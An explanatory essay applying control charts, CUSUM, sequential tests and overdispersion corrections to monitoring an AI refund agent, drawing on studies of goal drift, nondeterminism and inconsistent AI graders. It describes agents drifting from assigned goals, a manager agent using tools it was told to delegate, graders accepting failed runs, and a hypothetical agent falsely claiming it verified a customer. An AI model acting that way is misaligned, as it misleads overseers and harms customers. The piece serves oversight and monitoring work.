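The paper also tests a correction that resembles a one-sided dead zone. The correction acts only when the model's internal activity falls short of a threshold towards the assistant end, and pushes it back to that threshold. The best settings reduced harmful responses to one set of manipulative prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Constant steering towards the assistant end also reduced harmful responses, but slightly increased refusals in some models. The threshold was close to the average for ordinary assistant replies, so the correction probably acted on many harmless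 ones too. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a business using a closed model doesn't have.

### When errors stay in the record

Drift did persist in other experiments. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated share portfolio with the goal of minimising carbon emissions. The agents first had to pursue profit for a set number of steps, then recognise when to switch back. All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted even after 64 steps.

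To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with gibberish, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents drift more because they imitate their own past behaviour than because the original instructions are far back. Most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

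*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models. All of them kept pursuing their assigned goal of profit for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations, despite a stream of messages urging them to care about emissions. The researchers then gave the models a record of 30 steps in which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had drifted, and let them continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned consistently to the assigned goal. In some of the goal-switching tests, models put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Each condition had only ten runs, and results varied a good deal between runs of the same model.

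In a simpler task, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model makes more mistakes when it can see its own past ones, an effect it calls "self-conditioning". Asking the model to check its work didn't fully solve the problem. Showing it only the most recent turns helped considerably, but that works only when the task doesn't depend on anything earlier. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), 15 models scored 39% lower on average when users revealed a task over several turns instead of all at once. The models often guessed too early and then relied on the guess. *MARS-Bench* (2025) also found that early mistakes accumulate, although the strongest models it tested handled extra turns better.

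These results fit together if persistence depends on the kind of error. A slightly curt reply from the refund agent may have no effect on the next one, so λ is close to zero for tone. But if the agent writes that it has verified the customer's identity when it hasn't, every later step can rely on that claim, and λ is close to one. It would be better to remove or correct the false statement, or to start a new run, than to push the agent towards caution, which addresses the error only indirectly. A single λ for the whole agent, or an average over many conversations, could hide this difference.

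### What the formulas assume about a correction

Even for behaviour that wanders, the operator needs a suitable way to adjust it. Vander Wiel and colleagues say control can succeed only if past data predict the process's next results well and staff can adjust something whose effect they can predict. Triantafyllopoulos, Stillman and Harris add in a conference abstract that the usual methods assume each change takes full effect before the next observation. They argue that engineers must relax such assumptions before applying feedback adjustment to modern manufacturing. The formulas above also assume that the operator has only one measure to correct and can undo a correction as precisely as they made it.

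Even at the polymer plant, the effect of an adjustment was hard to predict. By a rule of thumb, an extra gallon of catalyst changed viscosity by 0.75 units. The first analysis gave an estimate of about 1.1 units, and the engineers later settled on 1.5. Anyone using the rule of thumb would have made corrections twice as strong as they intended.

The effects of prompt edits are even less predictable. Menon and colleagues compared two system prompts that differed only in whether they told the agent to use its entire budget, including shares it already held. GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently with this instruction but not without it. Most other models changed little, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted slightly more. If an edit is five times as strong as intended, a gain of 0.2 becomes full correction. If it has the opposite of its intended effect, the gain is negative and repeated edits drive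 the process away from its target. Retraining has the same problem, since nobody knows exactly how far a batch of new examples will move a given behaviour.

Changing the prompt and retraining the model each affect more than one measure of an agent's behaviour. Del Castillo and Göb's policy for controlling two measures needs two adjustable inputs and figures for how much each input changes each measure. An operator who can adjust only the prompt may therefore be unable to bring both rule-breaking and wrongful refusals to their targets. Retraining is probably more likely to cause side effects than changing the prompt, because it alters the model that produces all of the agent's behaviour.

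Restoring an old prompt is easy for new runs, but a run already under way keeps its history. Menon and colleagues tested this by changing the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually did too. A developer who has kept the old model can reverse retraining by going back to it, but this undoes everything the retraining changed. Training in the opposite direction won't necessarily reverse the same changes.

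Retraining is also slow. If it takes 30 days and λ = 0.2, the process will have changed by the time the new model arrives, and even a perfectly judged correction leaves a variance of 2.2σ². With a prompt edit and a one-day wait for grades, the variance is 1.04σ². Delay does more harm when disturbances last longer and change the process more. In follow-up data from the polymer plant in 1989, Vander Wiel and colleagues estimated a typical miss of 3.4 units if staff always had the latest measurement, and 6.6 if they always had to rely on the one before.

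Some of an agent's settings behave more like the catalyst. Suppose the shop sends every refund above $80 to an employee for approval. The operator can use past refunds to estimate how many wrongful payments a limit of $60 would catch and how much staff time it would take. The new limit applies from the next run, and the operator can later raise it to $70 or back to $80.

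## How much does an agent's behaviour vary when nothing has changed?

The refund agent's standard deviation of 0.88 percentage points is based on the assumption that every run, on every day, has the same independent 4% chance of breaking a rule. In real agents, some causes of variation affect each run separately and largely cancel out over a day. Others affect many of a day's runs at once, so more runs won't average them out.

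### Random words and busy servers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible token, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same reply.

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two small models, up to 30 times each. At temperature 0.7, nearly every reply was different. At temperature 0, GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI serves over the internet, still gave the equivalent of seven different replies in 30 runs, and a Llama model that Nicholson ran locally gave about three. Slightly rewording the prompts more than doubled the variety. The study compared only wording, so two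 replies that approve the same refund in different words would count as different. It didn't measure how often the decision itself would change.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why a model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one is chosen. The AI company sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as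 "New York City". With software that keeps the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 replies were the same. However, that software was slower, and a business that rents a model from a supplier can't install it.

Server load rises and falls over the day, so it might shift the results of many runs together. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) offers some evidence of such shared shifts, though from only one problem and one model. It gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem 6,930 times and found daily and weekly rhythms in the scores, but no long-term trend. *GardenBench* (2026) tested many models on the same tasks every day for two weeks in August and also found slight fluctuations without a consistent trend, which could come from real differences between days or from chance.

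### Small differences that grow

An agent reads its own earlier output at every step, so one changed word can lead to a different tool call, which returns different information for the next step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of a coding agent at temperature 0 that matched for 93 tokens, after which one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

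To measure how much scores vary between identical runs, researchers combined three open models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, then ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the same 500 coding tasks. Depending on the combination, the standard deviation between repeats was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, and the best and worst repeats were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reliably narrow the spread. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time.

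Overall scores can look steady while results on individual tasks vary widely. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests agents on making programs faster. Across three rounds, the standard deviation of the overall score was 0.6 to 3.9 points, depending on the agent. For the same agent on the same task, the standard deviation averaged 6.9 to 13.2 points. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one coding agent's tests five times. The agent's quality score had a standard deviation of 0.94 points out of 100, but 16 of the 32 scenarios passed in some repeats and failed in others. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

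Some agents are more consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 computer-use tasks, and the agent got the same score every time on 48 of them.

Loose instructions and permissions also allow an agent's behaviour to vary. In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David asked a team of AI agents to work out 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5 in 290 separate runs. The manager agent was supposed to delegate the arithmetic, but in most runs it used the calculation tools itself. In some runs another agent called a tool for evaluating parentheses, although the expression had none. The developers could stop the manager doing arithmetic by explicitly giving it an empty list of tools.

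### Inconsistent graders

Even if an agent did the same thing twice, its grade might differ. Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks*, saved the records of 20 test cases for each of two data-analysis agents and graded every record five times. AI graders that saw the full record gave the same verdict all five times in 82% of cases on average. The figure was 92% for AI graders that saw mainly the agent's written answers, and 100% for fixed rules. But in a later test on 72 cases that people had labelled, the fixed rules marked every case as a failure, including all 39 sound ones.

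Other graders give inconsistent verdicts less often. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) graded 100 agent runs three times. One grader's verdict changed on six runs, and another's changed on four. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) repeated comparisons of chatbot answers ten times at temperature 0. On one benchmark, the share of verdicts that flipped was lowest for Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.13%, and highest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at between 5% and 10%.

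How much noise the grader adds to an overall score seems to depend on the test. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) found standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points when two models repeated the tasks, and 0.95 and 0.79 when the grader re-scored saved runs. These are rough estimates from three repeats, but the grader's noise was about as large as the agents'. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, the grader added very little noise.

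Occasional random mistakes by a grader affect a daily chart less than a change in how it grades all of a day's runs. Suppose the refund agent's grader misses 10% of broken rules and wrongly flags 0.5% of sound runs. The measured rate is then 4.1% instead of 4%, and its standard deviation is still 0.88 points. If the grader wrongly flags 1.5% of sound runs one day, the measured rate rises by nearly a full point.

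That can happen without anyone changing the grader. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared AI graders' verdicts with those of human experts on runs by four web agents. One GPT-4o grader accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs, depending on which agent had produced them. Graders also accepted failures more often on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. So a new model version or a different mix of requests could change the grader's error rate as well as the agent's. Human review is imperfect too, since two experts agreed on only 89.3% of the runs they both graded.

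### Different requests and limited resources

Even if a refund agent always responded to the same request in the same way, its daily rate of rule-breaking would vary because customers' requests differ. Suppose 90% of requests are routine and the agent breaks a rule in 2% of them, while the other 10% fall outside the refund policy and it breaks a rule in 22% of those. The overall rate is 4%, but it tends to be higher on days when, by chance, more requests fall outside the policy.

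The formula p(1 − p)/n, where p is the average pass rate and n is the number of runs, already includes the chance variation between runs of the same task. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) split the variance in an agent's results into variance between tasks, because some are harder, and variance within tasks, because the agent is inconsistent. For pass-or-fail results, the two add up to p(1 − p) per run. They gave agents the same questions up to 64 times each. On the hardest set of questions, inconsistency accounted for about 70% of the variance for GPT-4o with web search and 37% for GPT-5 with web search.

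Repeated runs of a benchmark use the same tasks, so differences between tasks don't add to the spread in its scores. For the coding agent that averaged 34.4%, the counting formula gives a standard deviation of 2.1 points over 500 tasks, but Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.5. The shop gets new requests every day, so its results vary both because the requests differ and because the agent can handle the same request differently each time. An operator who uses the spread from repeated benchmark runs to predict the spread in live traffic will probably underestimate it.

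The mix of requests can also shift for everyone at once. If the share of requests outside the policy rises from 10% to 15% after the holidays, the agent's overall rate rises from 4% to 5%, even though it treats each type of request as before.

Limits on time and computing resources can have a similar effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. More than half of the failed attempts ran out of time, though the share was 18% in one harness and 68% in another. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in one harness than in another under the normal time limit, but most of that gap disappeared with limits up to 32 times as long. Some tasks also had memory or disk limits so tight that even a known correct solution could hit them.

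Buchanan and colleagues changed the time limits deliberately, so their 20 points don't measure ordinary variation. But the result suggests how a slow server or payment tool could cause failures in runs that would otherwise succeed, without any change in the model. The effect on the refund agent would depend on how close its runs usually come to the time limit, and on whether the operator counts a timeout as a failure.

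### Splitting the variance of a daily rate

Let pₜ be the agent's underlying chance of breaking a rule on day t. It varies between days around an average p, with variance τ² (τ is the Greek letter tau). If the day has n runs, and the runs are independent once we know pₜ, the count adds a variance of pₜ(1 − pₜ)/n. Averaging over days and adding the variation in pₜ itself gives

variance of the daily rate = [p(1 − p) − τ²]/n + τ²

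The τ² inside the brackets is tiny here, so

variance ≈ p(1 − p)/n + τ²

The first term covers things that affect each run independently, such as randomly drawn words, an isolated grading mistake or which customers happen to write in. A slow server, a change in the grader's error rate or a surge in difficult requests after a holiday counts towards τ², because the day's runs share it. The same source, such as the grader, can contribute to both.

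We assume τ = 0.3 percentage points for the refund agent. Changes in the mix of requests could produce this much variation alone. The agent breaks rules 20 percentage points more often on requests outside the policy than on other requests, so the underlying share of those requests would only have to vary between days with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Runs per day | Standard deviation from counting | Total standard deviation | Share of variance from τ² |
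|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 70% |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 96% |

At 500 runs a day, ignoring τ makes little difference. At 100,000, the true standard deviation is about five times the one calculated from counting error alone, so control limits based on counting error would cause many false alarms. More data reduces only the counting error, so the total standard deviation can never fall below 0.3 points.

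To estimate τ², an operator can take the variance of the daily rates over a period without known changes and subtract p(1 − p)/n. A small shop will struggle to do this accurately, because with 90 days of data the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 7%, while 0.88 and 0.93 differ by only 6%. The subtraction may even give a negative number, in which case τ is too small to detect in the data. A large operator has more need of the estimate and can make it much more easily.

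Published benchmarks are little help in estimating τ. Researchers often run their repeats close together and on fixed tasks, which excludes most of what changes from day to day in a shop. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) tested a GPT-4.1 agent over five days, which is too few to measure τ well, and found fairly stable averages. Five runs failed on the Monday and four on the Wednesday, which the paper describes as a normal fluctuation.

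### Is the mix of tasks a common or a special cause?

A special cause comes from outside a system's normal operation, so whether the post-holiday surge is one depends on what the operator counts as part of the system.

If the system is the agent handling a given type of request, the customers are outside it, so the surge is a special cause that raises the overall rate to 5%. But the agent's rates for the two types of request are still 2% and 22%, and charts of those rates would show nothing unusual. If the system is the shop's whole refund service, including its customers, the surge is part of how it normally works, because it comes every January. The length of the baseline also matters, because three years of data include three of these surges and three autumn months include none.

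Whether a server is deterministic also depends on what counts as its input. Thinking Machines points out that a server can be deterministic if its input includes every user's requests, since the same full set of requests always gives the same outputs. But any one user can get different outputs from the same request, seemingly at random, because other users' requests vary.

In autumn 2025, users complained that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports that the company's engineers found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Users were connecting more tools, and in a growing share of sessions Codex summarised a long conversation to free up space, which reduced its performance when done repeatedly. A fixed test on one machine could have missed all of this, even though users' experience had changed. The engineers also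 found a bug that sometimes made Codex switch languages mid-answer, which was a special cause by almost any definition but affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

An operator can choose the system's boundary based on what they are considering changing. If it is the prompt, they can look at how the agent handles each type of request separately, because a larger share of difficult requests doesn't mean the prompt has stopped working. If it is the number of staff who recover wrongful payments, they can look at the whole service, because a wrongful payment costs the shop the same whatever caused it.

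An operator who redefines the request types after a bad week can blame almost any change in the agent's behaviour on the customers. It would be safer to choose the types in advance and keep them fixed, although a change in the customers can still go unnoticed. For example, requests outside the policy might stay at 10% of the total while the customers who send them become more persistent.

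## How can an operator tell a real change from ordinary variation?

A control chart shows the agent's daily rate of rule-breaking alongside its baseline average and control limits, which are set from an estimate of ordinary variation. The operator investigates any day when the rate falls outside the limits.

### A control chart for the refund agent

For a proportion, the usual limits are

p̄ ± 3√(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

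where p̄ is the average rate in the baseline and n is the number of runs that day. With an average of 4% and 500 runs, the refund agent's limits are 1.4% and 6.6%. The 5.5% day is inside them, so it gives no signal. The agent would have to break a rule in at least 34 runs to cross the upper limit, or in no more than six to cross the lower one. A very good day also deserves a look, because the grader may have stopped recognising a common mistake.

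By convention, the limits are three standard deviations from the average. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) reports that Shewhart defended this choice with a theorem. Whatever the distribution, no more than about 11% of a stable process's results can fall that far out. If the results follow a normal distribution, only 0.27% do, which means one false alarm in about 370 points, or one a year on a daily chart. *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, part of NIST's statistics handbook, calls the exact figure arbitrary and lets managers decide how much risk to accept.

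A small percentage doesn't quite follow a normal distribution, because it has more room to rise than to fall. A stable refund agent's rate would actually go above the upper limit on about one day in 460 and below the lower limit on about one day in 4,800. The distortion gets worse when each point covers fewer runs. If the operator plotted the rate every hour, an average hour would have 21 runs and less than one broken rule. Four broken rules in an hour would cross the upper limit, and this would happen by chance in about 0.9% of hours, or once every four or five days.

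The daily chart is slow to reveal modest changes. If the agent's underlying rate rose by one standard deviation, to 4.9%, the average wait for a signal would be 44 days. If it rose by three standard deviations, to 6.6%, the average wait would be two days.

Western Electric's engineers used extra rules to catch suspicious patterns inside the limits. They looked for three patterns on one side of the average: two out of three points more than two standard deviations away, four out of five more than one standard deviation away, or eight in a row at any distance. Each pattern is rare, but NIST reports that using all the rules together raises the false alarm rate to one in about 92 points. On a daily chart, that is about four false alarms a year, instead of one without them. Some users keep the rules but put less effort into investigating the signals.

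The chart counts a $5 overpayment and a $5,000 one equally, so a single very harmful run may need action even when that day's rate is normal.

### Fifty measures at once

Suppose the operator tracks 50 measures, splitting the agent's results by rule, tool and type of request. If the measures are independent and each has a 0.27% daily chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.9973⁵⁰, or 13%. An agent that hadn't changed would trigger false alarms on about 46 days a year.

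Bzik (2024), a former chair of a standards committee on quality and statistics, gives the example of a factory system that takes a measurement every four minutes, or 360 a day, and raises nearly one false alarm a day. Charting 40 measures on each of nine daily batches produces about as many false alarms. He complains that statisticians provide rules for reading a chart but rarely warn people what happens when they apply the rules hundreds of times.

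If measures overlap, false alarms come in clusters. An unlucky set of runs might raise the refund agent's overall rate, its rate of skipped identity checks and its rate for new customers on the same day. The operator could easily mistake this for three separate pieces of evidence.

Bzik recommends wider limits, provided they stay well short of the level at which the process would fail. Each chart would need limits about four standard deviations out to bring the daily chance of any false alarm across 50 measures back down to 0.27%. The upper limit for the refund agent's overall rate would rise from 6.6% to 7.5%. A jump to 6.6% would then take about a week to detect instead of two days.

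Tracking fewer measures can also make faults harder to detect, because a fault that affects one type of request may barely move the average. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested ways of monitoring AI products with AI graders, and simulated a mild fall in quality in only one topic. A test that pooled all the topics never detected the fall, even when the best grader scored 30% of the items, but separate tests for each topic detected it with the same amount of grading.

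Default thresholds can cause even more false alarms than running many charts. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring census data in which nothing changed. One index, common in industry, compares how records are spread across ten bins and gives an alarm above 0.2. It gave an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. The threshold stays the same however few records there are, and 50 records average only five per bin, so chance alone can change the spread a great deal.

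However, a detector that raises few false alarms can still miss real drift. Another method Singh tested raised hardly any false alarms but missed nearly all the drift he introduced. Singh concludes that stricter thresholds reduce false alarms when a detector checks many features, but his detailed results show the same number of false alarms with and without the stricter thresholds.

### A hundred thousand runs a day

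The formula for the limits leaves out τ, the day-to-day variation in the agent's underlying rate. The table shows what happens if τ is 0.3 percentage points, as assumed earlier.

| Runs per day | Limits from counting alone | Ordinary days outside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.4% to 6.6% | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 2.7% to 5.3% | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 3.4% to 4.6% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 3.8% to 4.2% | 54% |

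At 100,000 runs a day, a control chart would give a false alarm on more than half of the days with only ordinary variation. An operator who edited the prompt after each alarm would be over-adjusting, even though the chart would seem to justify each edit.

Health-care analysts call this problem overdispersion, meaning that results vary more than the counting formula predicts. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* gives an example from Britain's National Health Service. In each of 20 weeks, major emergency departments had about 280,000 attendances and dealt with roughly 95% of them within four hours. Counting error alone gives limits of about 95.2% and 95.4%, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them.

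The statistician David Laney calculates how much wider the limits need to be. He expresses each period's distance from the average in counting standard deviations. He then divides the average difference between neighbouring periods by 1.128, which is the average difference, in standard deviations, between two independent normal results. The resulting factor is close to 1 if there is only counting error. For the emergency departments it is about 11, and multiplying the width of the limits by it moves them to about 94.0% and 96.6%, with all 20 weeks inside. For the refund agent at 100,000 runs a day, the factor would be about 4.9 and the limits 3.1% and 4.9%.

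Mohammed and Laney (2006), in *Overdispersion in health care performance data*, present this as an alternative to the random-effects model that David Spiegelhalter had favoured. A random-effects model lets the underlying rate vary between periods, so it adds τ² to the counting variance, whereas Laney's method multiplies that variance. The two methods agree only when the number of runs is constant. On a quiet day with 25,000 runs, Laney's limits for the agent would be 1.8 points either side of the average, and the random-effects limits would be 1.0. Adding τ² seems more suitable for an agent, because a slow server or a change in the grader affects a day's rate just as much when there are fewer runs.

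Ignoring the number of runs can also create a false alarm. Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026), in *The I′-chart*, describe a clinic for children with diabetes where average blood glucose seemed to jump in April 2020, the first month of Denmark's Covid lockdown. Few patients came that month. Allowing for this widened the chart's limits, and the April average fell inside them. Similarly, if the refund agent had only 100 runs on a public holiday, its upper limit would be 9.9%. The researchers call their evaluation of the new chart preliminary, and they simulated mostly stable processes.

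When a chart's limits are calculated from past results, they also reflect past faults. If an unreliable payment tool raised the agent's rate every few days during the baseline, the limits would widen to include those days. A factor as high as 4.9 is therefore a reason to both widen the limits and find out what a day's runs have in common.

### How far to trust an alarm

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how common real changes are, as well as on the limits. Suppose the underlying rate has a 1% chance each day of shifting by three standard deviations, up or down. In 10,000 days there would be about 100 such shifts. Each would put the new average on one of the three-deviation limits, so about half of them, or 50, would set off an alarm that day. The other 9,900 days would give about 27 false alarms. About 65% of all alarms would therefore be real.

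Limits set at two standard deviations would catch 84 of the 100 shifts on the first day. But they would also raise about 450 false alarms, so only 16% of alarms would be real.

| Chance of a shift that day | Alarms that are real, three-deviation limits | Alarms that are real, two-deviation limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 16% | 2% |
| 1% | 65% | 16% |
| 10% | 95% | 67% |

The same alarm is more likely to reflect a real change on the day after a supplier changes the model than in a month when nobody changed anything. An operator can roughly estimate the chance of a real change by keeping a record of past alarms and their causes. This estimate would probably be too low, because some alarms without a known cause will have been real.

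The same reasoning applies to results inside the limits. The refund agent's 5.5% day was about 1.9 times as likely if the underlying rate had just risen from 4% to 6.6% than if it had stayed at 4%. If the chance of such a rise was 1% beforehand, the bad day increases it to about 2%. A rise to exactly 5.5% fits the day best, but even that would make the result only 4.3 times as likely and increase a 1% chance to about 4%. The agent may have changed, but one such day is weak evidence that it did.

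### Small changes that last

An ordinary control chart looks at each point separately, so it wastes the information in a series of slightly bad days. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds them up. To watch for increases, the operator calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 4 − k)

where xₜ is the day's rate in per cent and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total can't fall below zero, and it gives an alarm when it passes a limit h. NIST passes on a rule of thumb that k should be half the shift the operator wants to detect, with h at four or five standard deviations. To detect a rise of one standard deviation in the refund agent's rate, k would be 0.44 and h could be 3.5.

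| Day | Rate of rule-breaking | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 1.06 |
| 2 | 4.8% | 1.42 |
| 3 | 5.2% | 2.18 |
| 4 | 4.6% | 2.34 |
| 5 | 5.4% | 3.30 |
| 6 | 5.0% | 3.86 |

The rate never comes near 6.6%, but the total passes 3.5 on the sixth day. If the rate had gone back to 4% after the first day, the total would have fallen to zero within three days.

With the threshold h at four standard deviations, a CUSUM detects a one-deviation rise after about eight points on average, compared with 44 for the ordinary chart, and gives a false alarm about once in 336 points. Raising h to five reduces false alarms to about one in 930 points, but detection then takes about ten points. These figures are for a chart that detects only increases, so adding a second for decreases would double the false alarms. The ordinary chart is slightly faster at detecting a jump of three standard deviations.

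An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, also detects small shifts. The dead-band policy used the same average as its forecast, but here the operator responds to an alarm by looking for a cause instead of making an adjustment. With a weight of 0.2 on the latest day, the EWMA's standard deviation is a third of the daily rate's, so the refund agent's limits would be 3.1% and 4.9%.

Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend using one of these charts alongside an ordinary one, which is better at catching a single extreme day. They also warn against detecting changes just because the data make it possible. At 100,000 runs a day, a one-deviation rise is only 0.3 percentage points, which may not be worth the shop's time to investigate. A larger k would keep the chart from signalling rises that small.

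All these charts can be unreliable when one day's rate depends on the rates of earlier days. If an agent's memory of earlier runs makes one bad day more likely to follow another, a CUSUM can reach its limit without any new cause. The usual remedy is to forecast each day's rate from earlier ones and chart the forecast errors.

### Checking after every run

An operator watching a constantly updated dashboard might compare the latest results with the baseline after each new result. At the 5% significance level, one such test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. But the operator reacts to the first alarm, so the overall chance of a false alarm rises with each test. Testing a growing set of results ten times at even intervals raises it to about 19%. Li used a test of this kind on recent results to check whether an AI grader still agreed with people, repeating it after every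 observation. It gave a false alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing changed.

Some sequential tests stay valid however often the operator looks. One type works like a series of bets. The operator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the agent's rate of rule-breaking has risen from 4% to 6%. After a run that breaks a rule, the money is multiplied by 6/4, and after any other run by 94/96. If the rate is still 4%, the average multiplier is

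0.04 × 6/4 + 0.96 × 94/96 = 1

so the bet is fair. By a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939, the money then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the operator keeps betting. If the operator treats $20 as an alarm, the chance of ever getting a false one is at most 5%. If the rate is 6% from the start, the alarm takes about 700 runs, or a day and a half.

The disadvantage is that the money shrinks when nothing is wrong, typically by a factor of seven a day in this example. If a fault began in the third week, the bets would have to recover those losses before the test could raise an alarm. The operator could restart the test each week, but each restart would add another 5% chance of a false alarm. A CUSUM has a similar trade-off. Its total can't fall below zero, which keeps it ready to detect a new fault but lets false alarms recur. Li's tests choose the size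 of each bet from past results, which should reduce the losses while nothing is changing.

The bet is fair only if each run has at most a 4% chance of breaking a rule, whatever happened in earlier runs. That isn't true on a day when a slow server affects every run, and over 100,000 runs even a small excess could multiply the money enormously. Betting against a rate of 4.5% or 5% would leave some margin. Li's test also allows a margin, counting a fall in the average score as a decline only if it exceeds 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

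*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests sequential alarms on a question-answering language model. Human labels were scarce, so the researchers added labels from another model, which shortened the average time to an alarm. False alarms stayed below the 15% target throughout.

### Has the agent changed, or the grader?

Even a real change in the scores may come from the grader rather than the agent. To separate the two, Li keeps a set of items that people have labelled and regularly has the current grader rescore some of them. The items and human labels never change, so only a change in the grader can alter the gap between its scores and the labels.

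When Li replaced a Gemini 3.1 Pro grader with Gemini 3.5 Flash, this method detected the change in all 60 runs. A stricter grading prompt was harder to identify because it also set off the alarm for the product, but the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs. The method has to re-score the fixed items often enough to detect a changed grader soon after the main alarm. For the refund agent, staff could grade 200 old transcripts once, and the operator could have the grader re-score 20 of them each day.

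If both alarms go off close together, the method attributes them to the grader. That is reasonable when the grader's scores can no longer be trusted, but the method could miss a fault in the agent that began at the same time.

### Which baseline?

All these methods compare new results with a baseline, and a short baseline can be misleading. Shewhart wanted at least 25 samples of four before calling a process stable. Even after 25 days of the refund agent's results, the estimated average has a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points. If the operator measured 3.8% when the true average was 4%, the upper limit would be 6.4%, and false alarms above it would occur about once in 144 days instead of once in 460.

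NIST warns that changing the chart's limits frequently would make it useless, because its purpose is to compare the present with the past. Good reasons to recalculate the limits include a major change to the process, or at least 30 new data points with no known changes. Zwetsloot and colleagues add that the limits may be out of date if investigations keep finding only ordinary variation. An operator that accepts a new model version will usually need a new baseline. Xie argues that when an alarm reveals a lasting change in a language model, its users may have to suspend guarantees based on its old behaviour and recalibrate them.

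If agents are supposed to learn, a fixed baseline can trigger alarms for intended changes. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that shared answers to 50 questions. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time. Agents that couldn't replace old answers fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten, so the group had to keep learning. The researchers charted a summary of how the group's answers changed. The chart gave repeated alarms as the agents learned when its limits were based on an early period, but the summary mostly stayed within limits based on the most recent 200 steps. However, a moving baseline can also hide slow deterioration, because the limits shift along with it.

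The simulated agents were much simpler than a refund agent, but a shop whose agent remembers past cases faces the same choice. The shop could set daily alarm limits from recent weeks and also compare each month's average with the original baseline. With about 15,000 runs a month, the estimated average has a standard deviation of about 0.17 percentage points, so a gradual rise from 4% to 5% would be easy to see. Someone would still have to read transcripts to tell whether the agent had become worse or was handling harder requests.

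## What happens when a monitor interrupts an agent in the middle of a task?

A daily chart shows a problem only after the day's runs have finished. A monitor that follows each run as it happens could interrupt it before a wrongful refund goes out. This differs from the over-adjustment in the funnel experiment because the monitor tries to correct the run in progress instead of changing later ones. But some of the runs it interrupts would have ended well if left alone.

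### A failure predictor that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict whether an agent's run would fail. They used 7,636 steps from recorded runs, labelling each step by whether its run succeeded. On steps from new tasks, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.94, which means it would give a random step from a failing run a higher risk score than a random step from a successful run 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

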